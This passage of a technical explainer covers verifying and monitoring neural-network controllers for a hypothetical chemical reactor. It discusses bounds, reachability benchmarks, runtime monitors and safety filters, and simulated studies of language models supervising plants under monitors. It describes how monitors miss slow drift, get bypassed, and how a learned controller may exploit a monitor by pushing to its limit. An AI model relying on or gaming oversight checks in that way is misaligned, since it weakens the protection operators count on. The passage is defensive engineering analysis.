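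A bad sensor is harder to handle because both controllers may rely on it. If the only thermometer sticks at 80 °C, the range check passes and the fallback controller does not take over. If the agreement check detects the fault, the fallback controller takes over with the same faulty reading. The team therefore needs a fallback that does not depend on the suspect sensor, which might mean opening the coolant valve and closing the feed until an operator arrives.

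The envelope reduces the range of triggering conditions but also adds rows to the deviation list. These rows concern ordinary equipment and short programs, so a team can analyse them in the usual way. The team can also test them on the running plant by forcing a handover, which gives the operators practice and shows whether the rarely used fallback controller is still well tuned.

### Bounding a network's output

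Even with the envelope's limits, a test at the centre of each cell only shows how the network behaves at those points. Verification software instead calculates with whole ranges of readings. The principle is clearest in a network small enough to work by hand:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The sum x₁ + x₂ is at most 2, so the first ReLU is at most 2. The difference x₁ − x₂ is also at most 2, which gives 2 for the second. Adding them gives an upper bound of 4. The bound is valid but too high, because it would require x₂ to be 1 in one term and −1 in the other at the same time.

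Splitting the range of x₂ reduces the error. If x₂ is between 0 and 1, the first term is still at most 2, but the second is at most 1, so the bound is 3. The other half gives the same bound by symmetry. Cutting the range into pieces of width w gives a bound of 2 + w, so four pieces are enough to prove that y never exceeds 2.5, and twenty are enough to prove that it never exceeds 2.1. The true maximum is 2, which y reaches whenever x₁ = 1, since (1 + x₂) + (1 − x₂) = 2.

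Modern verifiers get tighter bounds by tracking how each unit depends on the inputs. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a widely used tool does this. The tool replaces each nonlinear step with straight lines that lie above and below it. On the range from −2 to 2, ReLU(z) never rises above the line z/2 + 1. If both terms of the example use this line, the x₂ terms cancel and the sum is x₁ + 2, which gives a bound of 3 without splitting. With x₂ split at zero, the same method gives 2.67.

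If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the tool splits the box and tries again on each piece. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, a 2024 paper that uses the same tool, notes that the bounds tend to tighten after each split, and the proof is complete when every piece passes. According to Li and colleagues, a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. The tool returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

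A narrow envelope makes this easier. If the engineers restrict x₁ to between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ to between −0.5 and 0.5, then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are never negative. So y = 2x₁ throughout the envelope, and the tool finds the exact maximum without splitting. In a larger network, narrower ranges leave fewer units that can switch between on and off.

For the reactor, the engineers might check whether the coolant valve is always at least 95% open when the temperature is between 84 °C and 90 °C and every other reading is in the envelope. If the tool verifies this, no readings in the envelope trigger that error, so the team has nothing to list. If the tool finds that the property is false, it gives a set of readings at which the network fails.

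Some tools come closer to producing the list itself. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a method in the tool CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, that repeatedly narrows an enclosure around the set of unsafe inputs. The enclosure may include some safe inputs, but it contains every unsafe input in the region searched. If the unsafe inputs fit into a few such enclosures, a team could enter each one in the list as a cause, such as "temperature 84 to 86 °C with feed below 20% and pressure above 3 bar".

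### Why exact verification can take so long

A tool can also split the problem into cases by whether each ReLU is on or off. The example above has two ReLUs, so there are four cases. With both on, y = 2x₁. With only one on, y is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, and with both off it is 0. The maximum is 2 in each of the first three cases, so this method gives the exact answer.

Each extra unit doubles the number of cases. At a millisecond per case, 30 units take up to 12 days and 40 take up to 35 years. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking input-output properties of ReLU networks exactly is NP-complete. No known method is therefore certain to run in a manageable time as networks grow, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Checking whether a given set of readings breaks a property is quick, however.

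The theorem concerns the hardest networks of each size, and a particular controller may be much easier to verify. In the reactor's network, a unit needs splitting only if its input can take either sign within the piece of the envelope under study. The difficulty still arises in practice. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026) say in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* that exact methods can be difficult to scale to deeper networks and plants with many state variables. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) point out in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* that faster, approximate methods may be too loose to prove a property that is true.

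### Following the plant through time

Closed-loop reachability analysis bounds where the plant could be after many commands, which a bound on a single command does not show. It starts from a box of possible plant states and bounds the commands that the network could give from anywhere in the box. It then uses the plant model to enclose every state that those commands could lead to by the next decision, and repeats both calculations from this new set.

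The calculation can go badly wrong if it treats the command as independent of the state. Let e be the reactor's temperature minus 80 °C. Suppose the network's cooling removes u degrees each minute, so that the next deviation is e − u, and a verifier has shown that u is within 0.05 of 0.5e. If e starts between −1 and 1, then u is between −0.55 and 0.55. Treating e and u as unrelated gives a next deviation of up to 1.55 °C. After ten minutes the calculated range has grown to ±63 °C, which is too wide to rule out a runaway.

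If the software keeps the relation between u and e, the next deviation is 0.5e, give or take 0.05. It is at most 0.55 °C after one minute and about 0.1 °C after ten. Both calculations use the same plant and network. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) preserves such relations by describing each set of states as a polynomial plus a small interval that covers the remaining error. The tool alternates network bounds and plant dynamics as described above, and holds each command constant until the next one. Shen and Chou tested the wider framework on robot manipulation and quadrotor tasks with up to 72 dimensions.

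Even with this refinement, errors build up over long periods. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a neural drug delivery system, notes that such closed-loop tools work only over a finite time for that reason. One way to prove limits for an unlimited time is to find a set of states that the plant can never leave. In the reactor example, every deviation within 1 °C leads to one within 0.55 °C a minute later, so the temperature stays within 1 °C of 80 °C for as long as the model is correct. Chaudhury and colleagues found such a set for a simulated vehicle, where the box at step 23 lay inside the box at step 22.

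*Vancomycert* also describes a two-part proof. Engineers first prove that any controller obeying a certain rule keeps the plant safe indefinitely, and then verify that the network obeys the rule. The paper's example is airborne collision avoidance, but the method suits the reactor too. Suppose the rule is that at 84 °C or above the coolant valve is at least 95% open and the feed valve at most 5% open, and that this cools the tank as effectively as a trip does. A tank just below 84 °C can warm by up to 2 °C before the next decision and up to 4 °C more afterwards, so it stays below 90 °C. The verifier only has to check the network's commands between 84 °C and 90 °C, without simulating the plant. The drawback is that a network obeying this rule would interrupt production whenever the tank ran 4 °C too hot.

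### How far the tools reach

The best public comparison is an annual competition for tools that verify neural controllers together with the systems they control. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers four tools and twelve benchmarks. The benchmarks are mainly vehicles, aircraft and pendulums, and none is a process plant. The controllers have at most a thousand units, five hidden layers, twelve inputs and six outputs. The table shows some of the results.

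| Benchmark | Hidden layers | Decisions covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 5 layers of 20 | 50 | All four tools verified it, in 0.1 to 3 seconds |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 2 layers of 64 | 30 | Two tools verified it, in 135 and 412 seconds |
| Same robot, training for robustness | 2 layers of 64 | 30 | All four tools verified it, in 2 to 33 seconds |
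| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 3 layers of 64 | 50 | Two tools verified it, in 33 seconds and 58 minutes |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 layers of 256 | 40 | No tool verified it |

The quadrotor is the closest match to the invented reactor. It has twelve state variables, and its controller has one more layer of 64 units than the reactor's. A proof covering ten minutes of the reactor's operation would span only ten decisions. The size of the reactor's network is therefore no obstacle, but this conclusion does not extend to refinery controllers. At ENEOS the AI system adjusts 13 valves, more than twice as many outputs as any benchmark, and controllers that use an hour or two of history have far more inputs.

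The starting conditions are a more serious limit. The quadrotor proof covers only starting positions and velocities within 0.4 of zero, with all angles and rotation rates exactly zero. The tool that took 58 minutes had to split even this set into 1,024 pieces, and a third tool, JuliaReach, succeeded only when each range was 100 times narrower. In another benchmark, on the attitude of a rigid body, each of the six starting ranges is 0.01 wide and one tool needs about 3 seconds. Covering ranges 1 wide with pieces of that size would take 10¹² runs and about 100,000 years. The tool could probably handle larger pieces, but the benchmark doesn't show how large. A reactor controller has to be safe from any starting point in its operating envelope, which is wide compared with these starting sets.

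Frequent decisions also make proofs harder. In a benchmark with a pole balanced on a cart, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds. CORA produced a proof only after each starting range was cut to 40% of its original width, which leaves under 3% of the starting volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the repeated interaction between network and plant makes the calculation more conservative. A reactor that needs one decision a minute is easier in this respect. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure on the docking benchmark to its nonlinear speed limit, since the spacecraft and the controller are fairly simple.

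The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and essentially the same cases were solved, although JuliaReach became much faster on several of them. Changing how controllers are trained seems more promising. Of the two robot controllers, one tool took 412 seconds on the one with standard training and 2.3 seconds on the one trained on sets of nearby states. Chaudhury and colleagues obtained a similar effect by penalising loose bounds during training. Two of their controllers behaved almost identically, but the software could bound the behaviour of one much more tightly. A company that wants a proof should therefore plan for it before training the network.

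### Chemical reactors

Work on reactors is at an earlier stage. In *Neural Network Based Explicit MPC for Chemical Reactor Control*, Kiš and Klaučo (2019) trained a network to imitate MPC on a stirred tank with several reactions. They reported that the plant and the valves stayed within their limits whatever weights they chose for the MPC's objectives. They tested this in simulation, so the evidence covers only the cases they simulated.

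The certified controller of Alsmeier and colleagues, introduced in the discussion of sensitivity, goes further. They simulated it for 80 minutes from each of 100 new starting points, some near the edges of the region where the method should work. Over these 16,000 decisions, the network's mean error was 0.00005 and its largest was 0.0009. It took 0.59 milliseconds per decision on average, against 20.7 for the MPC controller it imitates. These results are encouraging, but they come from sampled runs, and only the certificate could cover the points in between. The reactor is also isothermal (its temperature is constant), so the model cannot represent a runaway.

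The plant can be difficult to verify even without a network. *Formal Verification of Isothermal Chemical Reactors* uses formal logic to prove limits on concentrations. Its proofs rely on invariants, which are relations that hold throughout the reaction, such as conservation of mass. It found no useful invariants for continuous stirred tanks, and its bounds were quite broad compared with those from numerical reachability. A reactor like the invented one, where a rising temperature speeds up the reaction, would be harder still to verify.

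A separate question is whether the program in the plant behaves like the network that the engineers verified. Many plants use a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that may round numbers differently from the computer that trained the network. *Verification of Neural Networks Meets PLC Code* (Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2023) studies a neural controller that runs on a PLC in a cooling tower at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. According to CERN's *BE ICS activities*, the researchers compared a neural network verifier, a general theorem prover, CERN's own tool for checking PLC programs, and ordinary testing. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) addresses how to keep long-term safety guarantees valid when a controller calculates with limited precision.

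### What a proof covers

A proof covers a stated property, over a stated region, for a stated model of the plant, and each of these limits leaves work for the HAZOP team.

The usefulness of the property depends on how well the team understands the hazards. If nobody at the fertilizer plant had thought that the seal gas valve needed to close, nobody would have asked a verifier to prove that it did. A reactor controller could obey the 84 °C rule and still let reactant accumulate for an hour at 78 °C. The deviation list is a source of properties to prove, so a deviation missing from the list may also go unverified.

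The region has to match what happens in the plant, and the checks before each decision help enforce this. If the proof assumes that the temperature reading is within 2 °C of the truth, the agreement check can switch the network out when the thermometers differ by more than that. Lin and colleagues account for such errors by treating the reading as the true value plus a bounded error and widening the box of possible commands to cover every reading in that range. The checks support the assumption but cannot guarantee it, because all three thermometers could drift together.

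The model includes the timing of the controller as well as the physics of the plant. In the competition, three tools verified that a controller brings a pendulum into its target range when each command stays constant for 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool assumed that the command changes continuously and found that the same controller fails. Likewise, a proof for a reactor controller that acts once a minute would not be reliable for the same network acting every second. An error in the chemistry, like the one at Moerdijk, is more serious, because the proof would be mathematically correct but would not apply to the real plant.

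Within these limits, a proof can rule out a particular cause, such as "network closes the coolant valve when the tank is hot", for the whole envelope without the team having to find any triggering condition. Testing cannot do this. Retraining invalidates the result, but on problems the size of the benchmarks, engineers can repeat the calculation in seconds or hours, whereas rebuilding an operating record would take years.

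## Checking each command before it reaches the plant

A runtime monitor is a separate, simpler program between the network and the valves that passes, alters or replaces each command. Its checks do not depend on how the network arrives at a command, so engineers can use it without repeating a proof about the network after each retraining, and with controllers for which no tool can complete such a proof. Unlike the envelope checks in the last section, which examine the readings, the monitor examines the commands the network computes from them.

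Monitors range from a fixed limit on one valve to a calculation that predicts the plant's behavior several minutes ahead. The more elaborate ones interfere less with good commands and can cover more hazards, but they need a better model of the plant.

### Fixed limits and rate limits

The simplest monitor checks one command against a fixed minimum and maximum and sends the nearest allowed value to the valve. The tank must heat by no more than 1 °C a minute to leave the operators 10 minutes between the alarm and the trip. The engineers require at least 20% of the normal coolant flow and allow at most 80% of the extra feed. By the earlier formula, c + 0.5f + 0.5cf, a coolant command at its limit (c = 0.8) heats the tank by 0.8 °C a minute, and a feed command at its limit (f = 0.8) heats it by 0.4 °C a minute. Either rate alone leaves the operators their 10 minutes, but if the network sends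 both commands at once, the tank heats by 1.52 °C a minute and they have only 6.6 minutes.

Limits as tight as the mechanical stops described earlier would hold the pair to 1 °C a minute, but they would also block harmless commands. If the formula still holds when coolant flow is above normal (a negative c), a third more coolant than usual exactly balances a fully open feed valve. A fixed feed limit blocks this safe pair because the monitor checks the feed command alone.

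The engineers could instead limit the pair by requiring c + 0.5f + 0.5cf ≤ 1. That still lets the network heat the tank by 1 °C a minute until the SIS trips. Any fixed limit that permits some heating has this flaw, because the monitor does not receive the temperature as an input.

A rate limit compares each command with the previous one and restricts the change between them:

|u(now) − u(previous)| ≤ r.

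Suppose the limit r is small enough that the coolant valve needs five one-minute steps to go from normal to shut, and the feed valve needs five to go from normal to fully open. In the joint fault, the heating rate then rises in stages to 2 °C a minute. The tank is at 85.6 °C after five minutes instead of 90 °C, and it reaches the trip temperature after 12.2 minutes instead of 10. The limit should apply only when the coolant valve is closing or the feed valve is opening, because a coolant valve that reopened slowly would delay recovery.

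### The switching threshold

A monitor that receives the temperature as well as the command can stop the heating altogether. Below a threshold temperature, it passes the network's command to the plant. At or above the threshold, it opens the coolant valve fully and closes the feed, whatever the network commands.

The engineers work back to the threshold from the limit they want to respect, here the 100 °C trip, using the same figures as for the envelope. They subtract the 4 °C rise after full cooling starts, which leaves 96 °C, and the 2 °C that the worst command can add between one-minute checks. The monitor therefore has to act by

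100 − 4 − (2 × 1) = 94 °C.

With a threshold of 95 °C, the reactor could peak at almost 101 °C and cause a demand on the SIS. The threshold changes with the details of the plant and the monitor:

| Change | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 94 °C |
| Monitor runs every 10 seconds | 95.7 °C |
| Valves take 30 seconds to respond | 93 °C |
| Thermometer may read 1 °C low | 93 °C |
| Monitor runs every 5 minutes | 86 °C |

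The monitor can run more often than the network and intervene between the network's decisions. If it ran only as often as a supervisory controller that issues setpoints every five minutes, the reactor would have only 6 °C of room above its normal temperature.

The 4 °C in this calculation is not constant. With the 20 °C rise that stored reactant can cause after an hour of overcooling, a monitor that acts at 94 °C could let the temperature reach 116 °C. A better rule is to act when

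T + 2 + R ≥ 100,

where R is the rise expected from the reactant now in the tank. At 80 °C this rule acts once R reaches 18 °C, long before the thermometer shows anything unusual. However, no instrument on the reactor measures R. The monitor has to calculate it from the feed and a heat balance, so it relies more heavily on the plant model.

### Switching to a simpler controller

In 2001, Lui Sha published a general form of this idea, now known as the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as switching between a high-performance control subsystem and a high-assurance one. The monitor uses the plant's state to predict the state that a proposed command would produce. The command passes if the simple, high-assurance controller could still recover the plant from that predicted state. Otherwise, that controller takes over.

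A command can be checked for safety without judging whether it is correct. Sha (2008) explains in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that judging correctness may be impossible for a complex controller, but that a doubtful command is safe to carry out if the resulting state is still within the stability margin. One of his examples is a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers. The pump has to be safe whatever the patient does, even though nobody can verify the patient.

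On the reactor, the fallback controller can recover from any temperature up to 96 °C. At 94.5 °C, a command that only shuts the coolant valve would bring the tank to 95.5 °C, so it passes. A command that also opens the feed fully would bring it to 96.5 °C, so the fallback takes over. The plain 94 °C threshold would have stopped both. (This assumes that the heating rate follows a new command within the minute. With a slower response, the prediction has to include heat already on its way.)

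Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well over a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the region where the secondary one is stable. When a plant replaces PID loops with a network, the old loops are already a fallback with a long record, provided someone keeps them tuned.

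The benefit of Simplex depends on how well engineers can describe the region from which the fallback can recover. The survey in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that tests that predict only one control period ahead need little computation but become conservative when the underlying certificates are restrictive. If the reactor's engineers could prove recovery only from 92 °C, the monitor would switch 4 °C earlier than necessary. An alternative is to calculate the plant's possible future states while it runs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) presents this real-time reachability as a concrete basis for the switch, provided the calculation finishes in time.

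### Shields

Some hazards depend on the order or duration of events. A shield is a monitor that enforces rules written in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "always", "until" and "within three minutes". *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes shields as monitoring or correcting unsafe actions at runtime. A shield takes the proposed command, a simplified plant state and a record of recent events, and outputs either the same command or a permitted replacement.

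A rule for the reactor might be that the coolant valve must not stay below 20% open for more than three minutes in a row while feed is entering. If the valve takes two minutes to reopen, the shield has to start reopening it after one minute at the latest. Engineers therefore calculate in advance which states leave no way to obey the rule, and the shield blocks any command that leads to one.

With ten temperature bands, four values of a minute counter and 81 valve combinations, there are 3,240 cases, which a computer can easily work out beforehand. Ten rules, each with its own four-value counter, would raise the number to about 850 million. That is still feasible, but every further rule multiplies the total, so shields usually work with a coarse model of the plant.

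### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h measures how far the plant is from the edge of its safe region. It is positive inside the region and zero at the edge. For the reactor, a suitable choice is h = 96 − T. The monitor takes in the state and the proposed command and requires that

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(present state),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineers choose. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the point of the condition is that one step must not reduce the safety margin too quickly. With γ = 0.25, each minute may use up at most a quarter of what remains.

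| Temperature | Margin h | Fastest heating allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 16 °C | 4 °C a minute |
| 88 °C | 8 °C | 2 °C a minute |
| 92 °C | 4 °C | 1 °C a minute |
| 95 °C | 1 °C | 0.25 °C a minute |

Since the worst command heats the tank by 2 °C a minute, the monitor changes nothing up to 88 °C. Above that, it sends the command closest to the network's that meets the condition. If the network commands a closed coolant valve and a fully open feed (c = 1, f = 1) at 92 °C, the monitor sends the nearest command that heats the tank by at most 1 °C a minute. That command is c = 0.47 and f = 0.72, so the coolant runs at 53% of its normal flow and the extra feed falls to 72%. A Simplex monitor would have passed the original command at 92 °C and replaced it completely a few minutes later.

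These small corrections can leave the plant in an undesirable state. Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese (2025), in *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers*, explain that a barrier filter can create resting points that the original controller did not have, and that the plant may settle at one. In the reactor, if the network keeps sending the worst command from 92 °C, the margin shrinks by a quarter every minute. The tank reaches 95.8 °C after ten minutes and then stays just below 96 °C indefinitely. The reactor is safe, but it is 16 °C too hot and the monitor will not bring it back down.

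### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter plans several steps ahead. It takes in the present state, the network's command, a plant model and a bound on the model's error. At each decision it solves an optimisation of the kind used in MPC:

minimise ‖u₀ − u(network)‖² over a sequence of commands u₀, u₁, …, u₍H₋₁₎

subject to two conditions. Every predicted state over the next H steps must stay within the limits, whatever the model error up to its bound. The state after H steps must also lie in a terminal set, a region where a simple controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely. The filter sends u₀ to the valves and solves the problem again at the next decision. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, use a filter of this type on a drone.

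The terminal set matters for slow hazards. Suppose the filter plans ten minutes ahead and the network overcools the tank for an hour. The temperature is not close to any limit, so every ten-minute plan looks harmless if the terminal set restricts only temperature. If it also limits the unreacted feed in the tank, the filter begins to correct the network once too much feed has built up.

Computing time is a small obstacle to checking each command. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026), the network proposes a whole plan, and a quick test compares it with an existing safe plan. A complete decision took 0.32 to 0.46 milliseconds, whereas solving the full MPC problem took 12 to 35 milliseconds on average. The reactor needs only one decision a minute, so either method is fast enough.

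### A list of limits in place of a list of triggers

A monitor needs a list of conditions that the plant must not reach, but it does not need to know what triggers the network's unsafe commands. For the reactor, the list might contain the highest temperature and pressure, the highest and lowest liquid levels, and the largest safe amount of unreacted feed. The network might shut the coolant valve because of an unusual combination of feed rate and pressure, or a single faulty reading. In either case, the monitor receives the same command and applies the same test. The team can therefore record the cause as "controller sends any command" and list the monitor as a safeguard against it.

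Checking commands against limits solves part of the completeness problem. An exhaustive list of readings would need at least 10¹² entries, while the list of limits has five or six. A HAZOP is well suited to producing the list of limits, because each deviation with a serious consequence, such as "higher temperature" or "more level", identifies a limit. The monitor also makes the any-output assumption less pessimistic, since the team now assumes only the worst command that the monitor would pass. With the barrier function, for instance, the joint fault can no longer bring the reactor to its trip.

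The remaining part of the problem is whether the limits, and everything the monitor relies on to enforce them, are right.

### What the guarantee depends on

**Measurements.** A monitor set to act at 94 °C protects the plant only if its temperature reading is accurate. If the thermometer reads 3 °C low, the monitor acts at a true 97 °C and the temperature can peak at 103 °C. Lin and colleagues point out that the standard theory assumes the controller receives the plant's true state, and they discuss barrier functions that add a margin for measurement error. Such a barrier may not exist if the error is too large. On the reactor, a possible error of 15 °C would lower the threshold to 79 °C, which would prevent the plant from running at its normal temperature.

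**The plant model.** Under the 30% model error considered earlier (3.4 °C a minute and a further rise of 7 °C), a monitor set for the nominal reactor would allow a peak of 104 °C. The correct threshold would be just under 90 °C. Engineers can also adjust the margin from experience. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025) describes a predictive filter for continuous antibody production that learns its safety margin from past violations and relearns it when the average cost of violations changes. Learning from violations suits a quality limit, where a violation may spoil some product, but would be unacceptable for a runaway, where the first violation may destroy the reactor.

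**Valve authority.** The valves must be able to return the plant to safe operation. *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* (2023) calculates the states from which this is possible for a simulated reactor with a cooling jacket. If the reactant concentration falls below a certain value, the reactor becomes unstable whatever the coolant temperature. A monitor that checked only temperature could therefore pass a command that took the plant beyond recovery. The valves can also have less effect as the plant ages. If fouling made the invented reactor's temperature rise 12 °C after full cooling began, a monitor that acted at 94 °C would allow a peak of 108 °C.

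The filter works only if some command satisfies all the limits at once. Ajeyemi and colleagues assume such a command exists, but in practice there may be none. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whose benchmarks include a system of four connected tanks, reports that a conventional predictive filter found no feasible solution under heavy noise, while a learned filter recorded no violations. Engineers can let the filter exceed a limit slightly, at a penalty, so that it can always find a command. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did this, and they attribute the remaining violations, in about 0.2% of training steps, to it. For the reactor, a safer choice is to close the feed and apply full cooling whenever the calculation fails.

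A monitor can block a hazardous command only if its list of limits covers the hazard. A monitor built from the fertilizer plant's specification would have let the seal gas valve stay open, and one without a limit on heating cycles would allow the temperature swings that could crack the reactor's wall.

The monitor is software too, and Sha lists what engineers have to verify. Faults in the complex controller must not corrupt the monitor or the simple controller. The simple controller must run on time and work correctly despite every fault the engineers have assumed. Both programs are short enough to verify by ordinary methods, which is much of the appeal of the approach.

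### Monitors on simulated plants

The most detailed test on a process plant is Rosenthal's (2026) *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, in which a large language model set the purity targets of a simulated 40-stage distillation column every five minutes and conventional MPC moved the valves. Before each new target took effect, a monitor ran a copy of the simulated column 30 minutes ahead from its current state and checked the result against nine limits. If the copy broke any of them, the monitor kept the last target it had accepted.

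The monitor greatly reduced purity errors when the feed flow rose by 20% at two difficult operating points. Without it, the language model took the column's drifted purity as the new target in 6 of 10 runs at one of these points. With the monitor, the median accumulated purity error fell from 6.40 to 0.49, and the error in the worst runs fell from about 11.5 to 0.77. In one case without the monitor, the lighter component's share of the bottom product was heading toward 69% instead of the intended 1%. With the monitor, the impurity stayed just inside the limit.

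The monitor missed slow drift at first because each early target was only slightly worse than the previous one, and its 30-minute simulation stayed within all nine limits. By the time the monitor blocked a target, the last accepted one was already off specification. The monitor then held the column there and rejected the language model's attempt to return to the right purity because the move would have required a negative flow. A one-line change to the model's instructions removed the drift in all ten runs, so in this case correcting the controller worked better than relying on the monitor.

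The monitor had an unrealistic advantage in these tests because it made its predictions with the same simulator that stood in for the plant. Its model was therefore exact, apart from later changes in the feed. Rosenthal's study is also a single-author preprint about one column.

*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) tested a more realistic case, in which the monitor was not given the true disturbance, on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. A language model could change setpoints or switch on prepared protective functions. A separate program checked each action's range and rate, and ran a six-hour simulation for larger changes. The best-known model in the study, Claude Sonnet-5, kept the plant within its limits in all 39 episodes, against 24 of 39 for basic control. That difference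 reflects the combined effect of the model and the checks. A fixed table of rules with the same checks also kept the plant within its limits in the 15 dangerous episodes.

In one episode, every action passed the checks, but the level in one vessel still rose until the plant shut down. The same model, given less computation for reasoning, had misdiagnosed a change in the reactants as a sticking valve and made a series of setpoint corrections. The monitor's simulation left out the real disturbance, so actions that looked safe in the simulation could still fail to prevent a shutdown.

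Tests on mechanical systems give clearer violation rates. In *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learned controller that balanced a pole on a cart broke a limit in 23% of time steps. With a barrier filter it never did, and its score was almost unchanged (88.6 against 88.5). Training with a penalty for violations instead of a filter barely reduced them and lowered the score to 54.4. Each figure is an average over only three training runs. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* reports violations in 0.6% to 7.0% of episodes without a filter and in none with one, as long as the simulated system matched its model.

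### Needless interventions

A monitor can also block commands that would have done no harm. Of the 590 interventions in Rosenthal's main experiment, 534 happened because the target purity of 99% was also the upper limit. When the column settled a few hundredths of a percentage point above 99%, the monitor treated it as a violation. At one operating point, it rejected the correct target at the first decision in all 50 runs, and every run stopped because there was no earlier target to fall back on. At normal conditions, it blocked 110 of 120 targets in three of the five scenarios. The purity error in those scenarios was no worse than without the monitor, but the language model had no influence on the column after its first decision.

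A monitor may also intervene unnecessarily when it judges a command only by what would happen if the backup controller took over next. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review, calls this "safety evaluation on backup". Suppose the reactor's backup controller cools gently and allows a further rise of 8 °C. The monitor then has to act at 90 °C, even if the network was about to apply full cooling itself.

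Better design can remove many of these interventions. The filter in *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* at first required each new plan to strictly reduce the predicted cost, and it applied only 35.7% of the network's plans on a vehicle and 4.4% on a robot arm. Adding a tolerance that varied with the current cost raised these figures to 98.3% and 97.1% while preserving the proof that the system settles. In *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026), a barrier filter that also estimated the cost of later corrections cut the total cost of intervening by about half in a collision-avoidance test.

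Each needless intervention reduces production and distracts operators, so in a real plant someone will want to switch the monitor off. Neither Rosenthal's nor Alhazmi's simulation had an operator who could do this. The share of hazardous commands that go unchecked can be much larger than the share of time the monitor is off. Suppose the monitor is off 5% of the time, mostly on days when the reactor runs close to its limits, and the network sends hazardous commands ten times as often on those days. About a third of all hazardous commands would then arrive with the monitor off. A HAZOP team can add the row "no monitoring, operator bypass" and choose a suitable safeguard. The simplest is a single switch that turns off the network along with the monitor and leaves the fallback controller in charge.

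### Training with the monitor in place

Engineers often include the monitor in training so that the network does not wreck a real plant while it learns. Bloor and colleagues say that process applications typically need hard limits during training as well as in operation. Including the monitor can also improve performance, because a network trained without it may keep sending commands that the monitor overrides, which makes the valves move back and forth. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured both effects on a simulated drone flying a figure of eight, where a perfect flight scores 250.

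| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, light penalty for corrections | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, medium penalty | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, heavy penalty | 210.7 | 210.7 |

The controller trained without the filter lost about a tenth of its score when the researchers added the filter. The controllers trained with the filter did better when it was on, but those given a light or medium penalty for corrections could hardly fly when it was off. A heavy penalty restored the score, though every controller broke some limits without the filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) argues that training with a filter need not reduce final performance if the filter is permissive enough. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) treats using the same filter in training and operation as critical.

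This dependence weakens the monitor as a layer of protection. Suppose the monitor fails to act for one hour in every thousand. If the reactor's network sends a hazardous command once a year, one will reach the plant about every thousand years. If the network has learned to save steam by letting the tank warm until the monitor intervenes, and does so every hour, about nine will reach the plant each year.

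Engineers can look for this by running the network in simulation with the monitor off. *Who Earns the Safety?* (2026) scores violations before and after the filter to separate the controller's own safety from what the filter adds. One rule-based controller scored 0.736 before the filter and 0.302 after it, so its results in operation looked ordinary because of the filter. On a working plant, a log of the monitor's corrections gives similar information. If corrections become more frequent after retraining, the new network depends more on the monitor, and the team should revise its estimate of how often the monitor has to act.

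## Searching for failures by simulation

A monitor blocks only the hazards that someone has identified, and a proof may be infeasible for a large controller. Engineers can look for further failures by simulating the plant with its controller, monitor and SIS, and searching for a run that breaks a safety requirement. This directed search is usually called falsification. A successful search gives the team an example of a triggering condition that nobody had to think of beforehand, but it is much less clear what the team learns from a search that finds nothing.

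### Scoring a run

To search automatically, a computer needs a measure of how close each run came to failing. The engineers start by writing the requirement in signal temporal logic, a form of temporal logic for measurements that vary over time. For the reactor, "the temperature stays below 100 °C for a day" becomes

G[0, 1440] (T < 100),

where G means "at every moment" and the brackets give the period in minutes. Because the SIS trips at 100 °C, a run breaks this requirement exactly when it causes a demand.

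The robustness score of a run is its smallest margin:

ρ = the lowest value of 100 − T(t) over the day.

A positive score means the run met the requirement, and a negative score means it did not. Suppose the network misbehaves when the feed flow meter reads low. Three runs might look like this.

| Run | What the search set | What the network did | Peak | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Meter correct, tank starts at 80 °C | Kept the tank within 4 °C of its target | 84 °C | +16 |
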